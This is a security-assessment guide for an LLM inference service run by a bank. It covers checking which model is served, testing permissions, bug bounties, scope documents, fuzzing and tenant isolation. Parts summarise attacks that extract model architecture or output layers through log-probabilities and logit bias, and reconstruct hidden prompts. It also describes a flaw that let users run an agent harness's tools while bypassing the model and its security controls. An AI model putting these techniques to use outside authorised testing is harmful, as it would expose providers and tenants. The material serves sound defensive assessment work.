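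- Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, used only the log-probability of each token the model actually chose. Across 32 open models, their estimates of hidden size were off by 23% on average, but by about 40% for a group of larger ones. They also estimated the number of layers from response times.
- Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, could tell from a single request which number format a model used for its scores. An engine can store weights and scores in different formats, so this doesn't settle how heavily a provider has compressed the weights.
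- Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, needed no probabilities. Adding a bias rounds a score in a way that depends on the score's size, and this can change which token wins. They recovered the complete output layer of one small model in an equivalent form. Subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the bias can remove the leak they discovered, but not the older ones that rely on bias.

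Ellis and colleagues' attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens for each model. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, an approximate answer would cost $400,000, and a provider should notice the traffic. Chen and Gong's result is more relevant to an operator, who might otherwise assume that hiding the probabilities makes logit bias safe.

Returned probabilities can also put the application's secrets at risk. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) studies how an attacker could use them to reconstruct a hidden prompt.

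Distillation means training a rival model on an endpoint's ordinary answers, without using the score fields. The rival learns to imitate the served model's behaviour, but the process does not recover that model's weights. The server has no flaw to fix, since it returns what the customer paid for. Quotas, contract terms and monitoring for unusual volumes can limit distillation, and an assessor should report it separately from leaks through the score fields.

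### What the assessor does

To check which model is served, the assessor needs a trusted reference copy with the publisher's exact weights, template and number format. Running it twice, ideally on two types of GPU, shows how much variation to expect from a service running the stated model. For a closed model, the assessor can use the developer's own service or answers saved from an earlier date, but these show only whether two services agree.

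The reference and the endpoint should receive the same prompts, and every request should state the temperature and other settings. Some prompts should be private, so that a provider can't recognise them, and some should resemble the bank's real work. Gao and colleagues found more differences with coding and instruction prompts than with passages from Wikipedia.

The number of requests needed depends on the suspected change. Forty one-word answers may be enough to expose an unrelated model, but detecting subtle compression takes thousands of tokens. To catch occasional substitution, the assessor needs to spread requests over time. If a provider diverts 5% of requests at random, about 60 requests give a 95% chance that at least one is diverted, but the assessor then has to recognise it. Token counts can sometimes help. On the day of Parikh's audit, four of ten ordinary requests for Llama 4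 Maverick returned token counts matching Gemma's. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead tries to estimate the share of diverted requests from all the answers together.

If the answers differ, further tests can narrow down the cause:

| Possible cause | Follow-up test |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden prompt or changed template | Compare the billed input tokens with the count from the official template |
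| Default prompt that callers can replace | Send a system prompt and see whether the extra tokens disappear |
| Different temperature or reasoning setting | Run the reference copy with other settings |
| Heavier compression | Compare the answers with 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the reference |
| Different model | Compare the answers with profiles of other models, and the token counts with their tokenizers |

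The assessor should report the difference, the settings and the remaining explanations, then ask the provider for its configuration. A provider that wants to prove what it runs needs stronger evidence than its answers, such as hardware attestation.

To check for leaks, the assessor lists every probability field the endpoint accepts or returns, through each gateway route and with each kind of key. The most important things to check are how many log-probabilities a caller can get, whether logit bias works, and whether one request can use both. Cai and colleagues found that log-probabilities were the strongest software evidence of a model's identity, so removing them makes it harder for honest customers to check the service. Refusing logit bias while returning a few log-probabilities is a reasonable compromise for many services.

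The bank risks little here because its base model's weights are already public. The chatbot needs neither field, so the gateway can block both for the chatbot's key. If the bank later trains a private model, it should repeat the check before giving outsiders direct access to the endpoint.

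## Deciding what to test, with whose permission and how independently

The bank can run nearly all the tests described so far on its own GPU servers. Running some of them against the outside provider that handles its overflow traffic would break that provider's rules, and a few could harm the provider's other customers. The scope of an assessment therefore depends first on who runs each part of the serving layer.

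### What a customer may test in each kind of deployment

The bank could run the inference engine itself. It could also use a managed endpoint, where a cloud company runs the engine and the bank controls the settings from its own cloud account. Or it could call a provider's public API, for which it holds only a key. The table splits self-hosting in two because renting the machines changes the permissions needed for testing.

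| Deployment | The customer may test | The provider has to agree to | The customer needs the provider's evidence for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own engine on own machines | Everything, including crashes and internal ports | Nothing, unless test traffic reaches an outside service | Hardware and firmware |
| Own engine on rented cloud machines | Routes, ports, engine code and model files | Tests that could overload or stop a service, where the provider allows them at all | Separation between the cloud's customers |
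| Managed endpoint | Permissions, network settings, logging, and what its own accounts can learn about each other | Heavy load, and most tests of the service itself | Engine version, patch dates and internal messages |
| Public API | Keys, quotas, output fields, and what its own accounts share | Heavy fuzzing, crash tests and attempts to extract weights | Almost everything behind the address |

The large cloud companies let customers run many security tests on rented machines without asking first. Since June 2017, Microsoft has not required approval for penetration tests of a customer's own Azure resources, and customers may scan and fuzz their own virtual machines. An outside consultancy needs written authorisation from the customer, because Microsoft doesn't grant it on the customer's behalf. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* permits tests of a customer's own infrastructure without approval,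 but only for listed services. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* requires no notice, provided the tests affect only the customer's own projects.

The rules on denial of service are harder to apply. Microsoft bans tests that demonstrate or even simulate it, whatever the customer has authorised. Testing for the starvation fault in vLLM would put no strain on Azure's network, because the fault needed only one valid request at a time, but the test's purpose is to show a denial of service. Microsoft also encourages customers to send surge traffic to their own applications, and its rules don't make clear whether the starvation test would fall under that encouragement or under the ban. A bank on Azure should get a written answer from Microsoft or run the test on a machine it owns. Microsoft and AWS both let approved partners simulate network floods, but those simulations could easily miss a scheduling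 fault like the one in vLLM.

With a managed endpoint, the customer loses access to the engine. According to a 2024 answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, customers may test resources in their own account but not AWS's services themselves. Not every service is on the permitted list, either. For Connect Customer, AWS refers customers with security requirements to their account team. The bank would therefore have to look up the exact service it uses rather than rely on a general statement that AWS allows penetration testing.

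AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw in a managed service, a harness that runs AI agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. A logged-in user could send a message that ran one of the harness's configured tools directly, bypassing the model and the security controls around it. A customer might have found the flaw by sending crafted requests to its own harness. But AWS was responsible for repairing the code, and customers who relied on the service had to watch for AWS's bulletin.

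An assessor can do a fair amount of testing on a public API with two accounts of their own. Microsoft encourages researchers to create trial tenants and test whether one can reach the other. OpenAI's July 2024 security rules limited researchers to their own accounts. The four-request test for a shared cache fits within both sets of rules, because both accounts and all the text belong to the assessor. Fuzzing with many concurrent requests does not, because real customers' requests may be in the same batch. Microsoft also forbids researchers to extract model weights and architectures without permission. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's agreement before they recovered part of its models, and a bank that wanted to repeat their work on a rented model would also need the provider's agreement. OpenAI's disclosure policy explains how to request authorisation.

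### Bug bounties are a narrow kind of permission

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It usually comes with a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. For a public API, the programme may be an outsider's only standing permission to test.

The main model developers treat server flaws separately from bad model behaviour. Anthropic's public programme, under its policy of 7 May 2026, covers infrastructure and code but excludes harmful model output, denial of service and compromises by insiders. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as hijacked agents, but sends reports of access beyond a user's permissions to a separate security programme. Google's AI programme covers its flagship products, including Search and the Gemini apps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A flaw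 in an endpoint on Google's cloud more likely falls under Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which in principle cover any cloud product that handles reasonably sensitive user data.

Some of the exclusions matter a lot for inference engines. AWS's July 2025 policy lists descriptive error messages among findings that don't qualify on their own, although the attack chains in vLLM and Triton both began with one. Anthropic generally excludes widely publicised flaws until a patch has been available for 30 days, whereas the first attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy came within 13 hours of the advisory reaching GitHub's main page. Both exclusions are sensible for a company that would otherwise receive too many trivial or duplicate reports, but they make a provider's bounty record poor evidence about leaks through error messages or how quickly the provider patches its engine.

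Publication terms can also clash with a consultancy's contract. Anthropic asks researchers not to tell any third party about a flaw until it gives written permission. If a consultancy working for the bank found a flaw in Anthropic's API under those terms, the bank would arguably be a third party, and the consultancy's contract would require a report that the policy forbids. The bank and the consultancy should settle this before testing starts, for example by having the bank take part in its own name.

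One company's permission to test also doesn't cover another company's systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that a contractor runs, even under an Anthropic domain. Google's bounty programme doesn't authorise tests of applications that its cloud customers host, and AWS lets customers test only their own accounts and resources.

The bank could cross such a boundary by accident. A load test of its endpoint would send excess requests through the gateway's overflow route to machines whose owner has not agreed to the test. The bank has to switch that route off before the test begins.

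### Who is responsible for which part

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards, maintains the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls in 18 domains. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) distinguish three roles, with separate guidance for each. A model provider supplies the model, an orchestrated service provider supplies the platform that runs and connects models, and an application provider builds the product.

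One company can hold several roles. The bank is the service provider for its own GPU servers and the application provider for the chatbot, summariser and coding tool. The outside publisher it downloads the model from is the model provider, and the outside company that handles overflow traffic is the service provider for that traffic. A developer such as Anthropic is both model provider and service provider when it sells access to its own model.

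The roles help decide who has to fix a finding. If the chat template in the bank's model contains a hidden instruction, the publisher or whoever redistributed the file may be at fault, but the bank has to fix it because it chose to load the file and can replace it the same day. If the chatbot accepts a customer identifier from the customer's browser, the application team has to fix that, even though the damage appears in the gateway's quotas. The bank should record one owner for each component, including the model store and the keys, which several teams use and none may consider its own.

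The Cloud Security Alliance asks all three kinds of provider for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. For service providers, it names model-serving security, isolation between tenants and operational resilience as priorities. This is unusually direct support for testing the serving layer separately. The matrix is a voluntary standard, so a customer can insist on it only if a contract refers to it.

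### Criteria to test against

An assessor who finds nothing wrong needs to say what they checked, and published criteria make that easier. The available criteria cover configuration and access control better than they cover faults specific to a shared inference engine.

| Criteria | Contents | What bears most on the serving layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP's AI Testing Guide 1.0 | 32 tests: 14 for applications, 7 for models, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data | Supply-chain tampering and resource exhaustion |
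| OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) 1.0 | 191 requirements in 12 chapters, at three levels | Chapters on infrastructure, access control, model supply chains and monitoring |
| The AI Controls Matrix | Controls in 18 domains, with guidance by role | Serving security and tenant isolation as audit priorities |

The other four infrastructure tests in the AI Testing Guide concern plugin boundaries, misuse of capabilities, poisoned fine-tuning and theft of models during development. None of the six is explicitly about tenant isolation or the engine's memory safety. An assessor could extend the resource-exhaustion test to cover one client depriving others of resources, but nothing in the guide suggests that every assessor will. A buyer who reads that an endpoint "passed the OWASP infrastructure tests" should ask separately about tenant isolation and memory safety.

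AISVS is the better basis for a contract because each of its requirements is meant to be testable on its own. OWASP intends level 1 for every AI system, level 2 for systems that handle personal data or face customers, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. It recommends at least level 2 for most production systems, which would include the bank's. Each requirement has an identifier. Under v1.0-C9.4.3, for example, the assessor verifies that agents' credentials rotate on a defined schedule. The version number belongs in the scope document, since identifiers may change in later releases.

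Credential rotation suits a checklist well. An assessor looks up the schedule, checks that the credentials changed when they should have, and records a pass or a fail. An assessor can't test "no tenant's request can change another's answer" as completely, because the number of possible combinations of requests has no practical limit. They can report how long they searched and what they found, but recording a pass would overstate the evidence. Memory safety in an image decoder has the same limitation.

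RAND, a research organisation, has a broader set of *Baseline Security Controls*. For AI systems in operation, they include hardened servers and APIs, checks on containers and their dependencies, segmented networks, and a separate access token for each application. One control limits which internal services a model can reach, partly to prevent server-side request forgery. These controls would have reduced the harm from many of the flaws found in 2026. But none of the operating controls explicitly covers isolation between tenants, so the bank could satisfy them all with three tenants sharing one engine and no separation between them in its cache.

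OWASP also leaves conventional penetration testing out of its AI security testing chapter, saying that other resources already cover it. That is reasonable for a chapter on AI red teaming, but it leaves a gap for flaws such as deserializing pickle data received on an open port, which an AI red team may consider outside its scope. The bank should therefore use AISVS at level 2 for configuration and access, and write its own tests for tenant isolation, memory safety and internal messages.

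### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance requires assessors to be independent of the teams that develop and operate the system. The bank's internal audit department could meet that requirement. So could a consultancy hired by the GPU team, although it would have a reason to keep the team happy if it hoped to be hired again. Having the bank's risk committee choose and pay the consultancy would remove some of that pressure at almost no extra cost.

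Who sets the scope probably matters more to an assessment's independence than who pays the fee. An operator that expects trouble in its internal ports can exclude them, and even an honest assessor's report will then leave out the worst problem. Some exclusions are unavoidable, such as another company's servers. The report should list everything the assessor asked to test but couldn't, with the operator's reason, so that readers can tell a component that passed from one that nobody examined.

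Researchers' right to publish varies between bounty programs, even within one company. Anthropic supports that right under its public bounty and asks to coordinate the timing. Its separate bounty for model safety requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI's 2024 rules kept details confidential until the company released them, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Google writes in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that "we buy bugs, not silence", though researchers who want a reward have to allow time for a fix.

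A paid assessor normally has only the rights the contract gives, which may be none. If the operator alone decides what to publish, outsiders will mostly see favourable reports. The contract can reduce this bias by requiring that a summary be published whatever the result, and by letting the assessor object publicly if the operator misquotes it.

A provider's customers face the same questions about an assessment that somebody else commissioned. For AgentCore, AWS lists many compliance programmes, including ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. AWS had completed an internal assessment against them, but its outside auditors were not due to review and test the service until their next audit cycles. The list is accurate, but a customer who skimmed it could easily mistake it for outside approval. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* also mentions regular outside audits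 of the company's infrastructure, but an audit of the whole cloud may not have examined a new service closely.

The bank should therefore ask its overflow provider which service and engine version the assessors tested, when, and with what access. It should also ask whether they put two tenants on one engine and tried to make them interfere with each other, and which findings remain open. If the provider won't share the report, a letter from the assessor answering those questions is still useful. The bank can learn very little about how well its prompts are protected in a shared KV cache from a certificate that covers only the provider's management procedures.

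Legal duties to commission outside audits are recent and narrow. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law covers companies that develop the most advanced models, so it wouldn't apply to the bank or to a provider that only serves other developers' models. Frontier developers often run their own endpoints, but an audit of the developer may not include an attack on its inference engine. Financial regulation may separately require banks to test their systems, whether or not those systems use AI.

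### What the scope document has to settle

A list of assets is of little use without versions, because "the vLLM servers" could be running different code next month. The document should record the engine's exact build, the libraries installed with it, the start-up flags, the model files and the gateway release, because flaws have come from each. It should also name the features in use, such as split serving or video input, since these determine which known flaws apply.

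The document should then name the attackers, because a test without a defined attacker tends to drift towards whatever the tester does best. Four kinds cover most of the serving layer:

- An outsider has no key and may reach only the gateway, or a web page that an employee opens.
- A paying tenant has a valid key, like a developer using the bank's coding tool. A chatbot customer is a weaker version.
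- A malicious model publisher controls the files the engine loads but never connects to the bank.
- An insider has an office laptop, an ordinary gateway account or permission to write to the model store.

The assessor's access is a separate decision from the access the attacker is assumed to have. An assessor can read the source code while testing what an outsider without it could do. This saves the time an outsider would spend learning the system, which is usually more useful to the bank than a realistic estimate of how long an outsider would take. It also lets the assessor find flaws, such as a hardcoded `trust_remote_code` setting, that might take weeks to discover from outside.

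Most dangerous tests belong on a replica. The replica needs two servers so that the assessor can test the traffic between them. It doesn't need the full model for every test, and a small KV cache can be an advantage because it fills sooner. If the bank limits the replica's cache to 15 GB, five 10,000-token contracts will fill it, compared with about 45 on a production server. The assessor should still confirm any serious timing or slowdown results at full size during a maintenance window. The assessor also needs to check the production system, because a port that someone opened there won't show up on the replica.

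Stop conditions should be specific enough that a tester can apply them at any hour without legal advice. For other people's data, the bank can start from the providers' rules. Microsoft tells researchers who reach such data by accident to stop immediately, report it and delete it. The bank may need some evidence to investigate, so its document could let the assessor keep a timestamp and request identifier but not the text. Using invented customers on the replica avoids most of the problem, because an invented name in the wrong tenant's answer proves the leak without the assessor having read anybody's bank details.

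Flaws in an open-source engine affect many organisations besides the bank. The document should specify who reports them to the maintainers, how long the maintainers have, and what happens if they don't reply, as happened when CERT/CC contacted SGLang's maintainers. The bank may reasonably want its own network left out of any publication, but it has no good claim to keep a vLLM flaw secret from other users.

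The first contract should also include the retest. Otherwise the assessor leaves, the GPU team marks the findings as fixed, and the bank has no independent evidence that they are. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for follow-up assessments that confirm each fix, with results from before and after it was made.

### A scope for the bank

The bank's servers are in its own data centre, so no cloud company's testing rules apply to them. Here is an example scope for its assessment, with invented versions and dates.

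| Item | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Questions | Can an attacker run code on the GPU servers, read or alter another tenant's prompts or answers, or stop the service? |
| Assets | Two GPU servers with vLLM 0.28.0; the gateway, LiteLLM 1.106.5; the model, chat template and coding adapter; the model store. An annex lists libraries, flags and file fingerprints |
| Attackers | An outsider, a chatbot customer, a developer with a key, a malicious model publisher, and an employee who can write to the model store |
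| Access | A key for each application, two test customers, source code, configuration and engine logs |
| Criteria | AISVS 1.0, level 2, for configuration and access; separate tests for isolation, memory safety and internal messages |
| Excluded | The applications' prompts and filters, the overflow provider's systems, and deception of staff |
| Location | A two-server replica with no overflow route. In production, only configuration review and light port scans, from 02:00 to 05:00 |
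| Stop if | A production server restarts, its median time to first token doubles for two minutes, real customer data appears, or signs of a real intruder emerge |
| Other people's data | Stop, keep the time and request identifier, delete the text, and call the security desk within an hour |
| Reporting | Critical findings to the bank within 24 hours; engine flaws to the maintainers within 72 hours |
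| Publication | The assessor may publish engine flaws after 90 days, or once a fix is out, without naming the bank. The bank publishes a summary that the assessor has approved |
| Retest | The same assessor repeats every critical and high-severity test within 30 days of the fix |
| Approval | The risk committee signs and pays. The GPU and gateway teams supply information but can't remove an asset without a written reason in the report |

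If the bank moved the same engine to virtual machines on Azure, it would have to revise the test location and the questions. It could still fuzz its own servers for wrong answers and memory faults, within Microsoft's limits on traffic. It would need a written answer from Microsoft, or a machine of its own, before testing whether one client can stop the service. With a managed endpoint, the bank also couldn't examine the engine's source code, logs and internal ports, and would have to ask the provider about them.

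## Carrying out the assessment, from inventory to retest

The bank's assessor starts with steps that only observe the servers and saves anything that might break them for the replica. The invented scope is still two GPU servers running vLLM 0.28.0, a LiteLLM gateway, and a two-server replica with made-up customers.

| Step | Input | Action | Evidence produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Inventory | The asset list and the bank's network ranges | Scan ports; read processes, versions and start-up flags | A dated list of what runs where |
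| 2. Known flaws | The inventory | Match versions with advisories, then check each flaw's conditions | Flaws marked reachable, unreachable or unresolved |
| 3. Access | Every route, with no key, a valid key and another tenant's key | Send each route a harmless request under all three conditions | A grid of replies |
| 4. Configuration and model sources | Live settings, installed code, model files | Compare them with the documentation and the record of approved files | Differences, with file fingerprints |
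| 5. Fuzzing | The replica and sample requests | Send malformed inputs, then timed mixtures of valid ones | Saved inputs that reproduce each failure |
| 6. Isolation, timing and identity | Invented customers and a reference copy of the model | Look for leaks between tenants and for differences from the reference | Paired requests and answers, with error rates |
| 7. Reach | An account with the engine's permissions | Try to read files and open connections | What succeeded, and which alarms went off |
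| 8. Report, repair and retest | Results of every step | Rate the findings, confirm the fixes | Findings, a coverage statement, results before and after |

Each step can also produce a wrong result that looks convincing.

### Finding out what is running

A port number is weak evidence of which server is behind it. Praetorian's *Julius* lists 8000 as the default port for vLLM, Triton, TensorRT-LLM and another NVIDIA product. Julius, an open-source tool, identifies AI services from their replies to ordinary web requests. According to Praetorian's *Julius v0.2.0*, it recognises 63 services in that version but doesn't look for vulnerabilities. Earlier versions mistook SGLang for Ollama, and some checks silently failed over HTTP/2, so an assessor can misidentify a server or miss it.

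The bank's assessor has access to the machines, so they can also use each machine's operating system to list its open ports and the process that owns each one. If a port appears in that list but not in the network scan, a firewall is probably blocking it. If a machine appears only in the scan, it is missing from the asset list, and the assessor should find out who runs it.

The version should come from the running process. A package list shows what the bank installed, but an engine that nobody restarted after an upgrade still runs the old code.

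### Comparing versions with known flaws

AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from Tencent, identifies AI software over the network and looks up its known flaws. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 components and state that these numbers measure scope, not effectiveness. Most of the rules compare version numbers, but 87 report a flaw whenever the component is present. The scanner's most trustworthy results come from checks that confirm an exposure directly, for example by requesting a configuration file and finding a credential in it.

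If the scanner can't read a version, it reports every flaw on record for that product, including ones the bank fixed long ago. It can also miss flaws, because it treats the label "latest" as newer than any release. An old copy of vLLM that still carries this label would match none of the rules about old versions. According to Tencent's release notes, the scanner has supported SGLang only since 28 May 2026. Cankurt warns in *AI-Infra-Guard* that the scanner's default installation has no login, so an assessor who leaves it running could add an exposed service to the bank's network.

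Even a correct version match doesn't prove that the bank is exposed. According to the vulnerability listing vuln.today, CVE-2026-116180 lets one client crash the vLLM engine for every tenant in versions 0.8.5 to 0.31.0. The bank's version is in that range, but the crash requires a connector that moves KV-cache entries in and out of the engine, and the bank doesn't use one. The assessor would mark the flaw as present but unreachable.

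### Testing every route with three kinds of key

According to Red Hat's instructions for its version of vLLM, a chat request should return code 200 with a valid key, 401 without a key and 403 with an invalid one. The assessor checks whether every route behaves this way, first at the engine and then through the gateway.

Tests for access without a key should include the routes that the documentation lists as protected. From version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, a caller could use vLLM's protected routes without the key because of a flaw in how a web library and the servers beneath it handled requests. NixOS's *vLLM* gives this flaw a score of 9.1. The security firm X41 found it while auditing source code, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*.

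A 400 or 405 response usually means that the server rejected the form of the request, though it is easy to mistake for a denial of access. If a protected route returns one to a caller without a key, the key check may not have run.

The third test uses another tenant's key. vLLM has routes for retrieving or cancelling a stored answer by its identifier, and the engine's own key doesn't distinguish between tenants. If the gateway forwards these routes, the assessor creates an answer with the coding tool's key, then tries to read and cancel it with the chatbot's key.

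The cnspec tool automates part of this work. Mondoo's *Secure vLLM servers with cnspec* describes checks for routes that work without a key, exposed documentation and performance data, missing encryption, and settings that let any website's scripts call the server. The tool can compare replies with and without a key, but testing a second tenant's permissions takes a separate run or a manual check. Mondoo says the scan doesn't cover the host's configuration, its environment variables or the network controls between nodes, so the bank could pass every check and still have an unprotected port between its two GPU servers.

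Another open-source scanner, AIMap, would probably give the bank false reassurance. It requests the list of models and treats a refusal as evidence that authentication is on. Its developer told Help Net Security (*AIMap*) that the scanner can't yet detect a server that requires a key on one path but not on another. vLLM is such a server, so AIMap could label the bank's engine as protected while `/invocations` remained open.

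### Reading the settings, the code and the model files

In 2024, the consultancy Kroll found two flaws in TorchServe, an inference server from the PyTorch project, partly by comparing its documentation with its behaviour. TorchServe opened three HTTP interfaces and two gRPC interfaces when it started. The documentation described access as local by default, but the gRPC interfaces, which included the functions for loading models, also accepted connections from other machines. The second flaw was in a setting that restricted where models could be loaded from, because a file path could pass its check and still lead outside the permitted folder.

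TorchServe 0.11.0 fixed both flaws. Version 0.11.1, released in July 2024, turned on access tokens by default and blocked remote models unless the operator listed permitted sources. Kroll also showed that anyone who could load a model could run code through it, but hesitated to call this a vulnerability because TorchServe was designed that way. The bank's assessor can accept that reasoning and still report a finding if people who shouldn't be able to load models can do so.

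Kroll's advice for other inference servers is to read the documentation, list the interfaces, and find out whether callers can load models, whether the server accepts unsafe formats such as pickle, and whether the operator can restrict each operation. On the bank's vLLM servers, three settings deserve a closer look because each can appear to do more than it does:

- An operator can pin a model to one reviewed revision. GitLab lists a flaw in which vLLM ignored the pin for some files and could load newer code, image processors or weights. The assessor should record a fingerprint of every model file the server opens, then start the replica with outside connections blocked. If it fails to start, it may have been downloading something.
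- An operator can restrict the domains from which the server fetches media. A permitted site could still redirect the server elsewhere, so vLLM recommends switching off redirects with a separate setting.
- If the bank links its servers with Ray, a system for spreading work over several machines, vLLM by default copies almost all environment variables to the workers. A storage password meant only for the API server could end up on every GPU machine. The assessor should therefore check the workers' live environment as well as the start-up script.

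AI tools can speed up the reading of source code, but they still miss many flaws. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three tools to search 20 projects for flaws similar to eight published ones. Two of the tools were InfraScope, which the researchers built, and Vulnhalla, which combines conventional code analysis with a language model.

| Tool | Candidates reported | Real flaws among them | Precision | Recall, out of 69 real flaws |
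| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InfraScope | 31 | 24 | 77% | 35% |
| Claude Code | 64 | 25 | 39% | 36% |
| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 | 38% | 14% |

The true recall is probably lower, because the comparison set came from candidates that the tools reported. Most of the 20 projects are for agents or training, and none is vLLM or SGLang. InfraScope's false alarms often involved features meant to run code, or files that only the operator controls. It mainly missed flaws in code it never reached within its limit of three rounds per project. With more rounds, it found further flaws in one project at about three times the cost.

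Such a tool is a good way for the bank to choose which code to read first, but a clean result is weak evidence that the code is safe.

### Fuzzing the replica

The assessor starts with valid examples of every type of input the endpoint accepts, including those that none of the bank's applications send, and alters them to test the parsers. Code that turns images, output schemas and model files into internal data deserves the most time.

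*Breaking AI Inference Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk by Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, explains how their company, FuzzingLabs, chose its targets for that year's Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest. The contest's first AI category had six targets: Triton, Ollama, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, and three databases used in AI systems. The team compared how complex each program was, how much of it outsiders could reach, how easily it ran on their own machines, how well its developers had tested it, and how much damage a flaw could do. They began with Ollama and Triton.

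The team fuzzed Ollama with malformed model files and found that one component accepted oversized fields and passed them to another, which copied them into a fixed-size buffer. The excess overwrote memory, and the team was close to using this to run code. Two weeks before the contest, a large rewrite of Ollama's code removed the flaw without any announcement.

The team found that Triton put a model's name into a system command without checking the name for special characters. Anyone who could load a model under a name of their choosing could therefore run commands on the host. The attack worked at the contest, but NVIDIA already knew about the flaw.

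Seven of the category's ten entries targeted Triton. One succeeded with a new flaw, two failed, and four used flaws NVIDIA already knew about. Four NVIDIA engineers had audited the contest software beforehand and found more than 20 bugs. Zero Day Initiative (2025), which organises the contest, records that NVIDIA hadn't yet patched the flaw in the first of these Triton entries. NVIDIA fixed the flaw FuzzingLabs used, CVE-2025-23316, in September, about four months after the contest.

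An assessor should confirm each flaw on the exact build the bank runs and then on the newest release, because the vendor may have fixed it without publishing an advisory. Even if the vendor calls the report a duplicate, the bank is vulnerable until it installs the fix.

The 2026 contest covered more of the bank's own software. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists LiteLLM among ten AI targets contestants attempted, and SecurityWeek reports a $40,000 award for exploiting it. Childs's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that contestants demonstrated 47 previously unknown flaws across all categories, including browsers and operating systems. All the teams Trend Micro questioned had used language models for some part of their work, and they reported many false alarms when searching for bugs.

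After testing the parsers, the assessor runs a concurrency fuzzer such as GRIEF with mixed traffic from all three applications. They need to watch every client, not just the one sending the unusual request. GitLab describes errors in vLLM's handling of output schemas that stopped the whole engine instead of failing only the faulty request.

A fuzzing run can look successful without testing much. If a basic format check rejects all 10,000 malformed requests, none of them reach the decoder behind it, so the assessor should measure how many requests reach the decoder. A replica with too little memory may also crash in ways the production servers wouldn't. Replaying the saved input with normal memory settings helps show whether a crash would also happen in production.

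The replica needs the same network protection as production. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), a paper on decoy AI servers, reports that internet scanners index exposed AI services within hours of deployment.

### Testing isolation, timing and identity

Each invented customer has a unique name and account number. The assessor sends these customers' conversations through the replica under heavy load and searches every answer for details that belong to another customer.

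GitLab lists a flaw that this search could catch. A number in one of vLLM's GPU routines could overflow, and the last request in a batch could then receive part or all of the first user's result. Such a flaw may appear only in large batches, so the assessor should repeat the search with a production-size KV cache.

The timing test checks whether two customers share a prefix cache. It can give a false pass if it covers only the first message of a conversation. On one vLLM route, a request that used a tool had the correct cache salt at first but lost it when the engine continued after the tool call. The salt must also be hard to guess, so vLLM recommends long random values over predictable ones such as account numbers.

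Images need their own test because vLLM lets callers attach an identifier to an image and uses that identifier, instead of the image's contents, to find stored results. If two tenants use the same identifier for different images, the second tenant can receive an answer based on the first tenant's image. The assessor can check this with two harmless pictures and two test accounts. A salt separates tenants in the prefix cache but not necessarily in the other stores of processed images, so the safest fix is to have the gateway remove caller-supplied identifiers.

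For the identity test, the assessor compares the loaded files with the bank's approved record, then compares the server's answers with those of a reference copy.

### Checking what a compromised server could reach

The assessor can do this step without a working exploit. The bank gives the assessor an account on the replica with the same permissions as the serving process, and puts dummy passwords where the real ones would be. The assessor then lists the files the account can read and tries to connect to the model store, the logging service, the other GPU server and an outside address the assessor controls.

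If the account can read a dummy password for the model store and use it to replace a model file, an intruder could keep control of the server after a restart, and might gain control of the second server when it loads the same file. The assessor stops after changing a harmless test file. The bank can fix this by giving the engine read-only access to the store.

A connection can fail without a firewall blocking it, because the container may lack the command the assessor tried or be unable to resolve the hostname. Retrying with a short Python script and a numeric address rules out both explanations. The assessor also has to compare the replica's firewall rules with production's.

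The bank's security staff should try to trace the test from their logs. Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that the usual way of connecting a container to a network can silently replace every caller's address with one internal address. The logs would still look complete, so staff could wrongly conclude that all the requests came from one trusted machine. If the assessor connects from three known machines, three different addresses should appear in the logs.

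### Rating three findings twice

Published severity scores for the same flaw can differ widely. CVE-2026-25960 let callers bypass vLLM's restrictions on which addresses it fetches. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25960* gives the score in GitHub's advisory as 5.4, OSV's *SSRF Protection Bypass in vLLM* lists 7.1, and cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-25960* (2026) shows 9.8 from NVD. The 9.8 is higher than the 7.1 partly because NVD assumes the attacker needs no account. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-25960 (GCVE-0-2026-25960)* (2026) includes a separate assessment that records no known exploitation and only partial impact.

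Generic scores can also rank leaks between tenants below crashes. Corgea lists the vLLM flaw that mixed up users' results at 5.3 and the lost cache salt at 3.1, whereas many crash flaws score 6.5 or 7.5. A bank that fixed flaws in order of published score could fix the leaks last.

The assessor should therefore give each finding a generic score and a score for the bank's own deployment. These three findings are invented:

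| Invented finding | Generic score | What is different at the bank | Score at the bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An internal port unpacks pickle data from any caller | 9.8 | The feature that opens the port is off on both servers | 0.0 |
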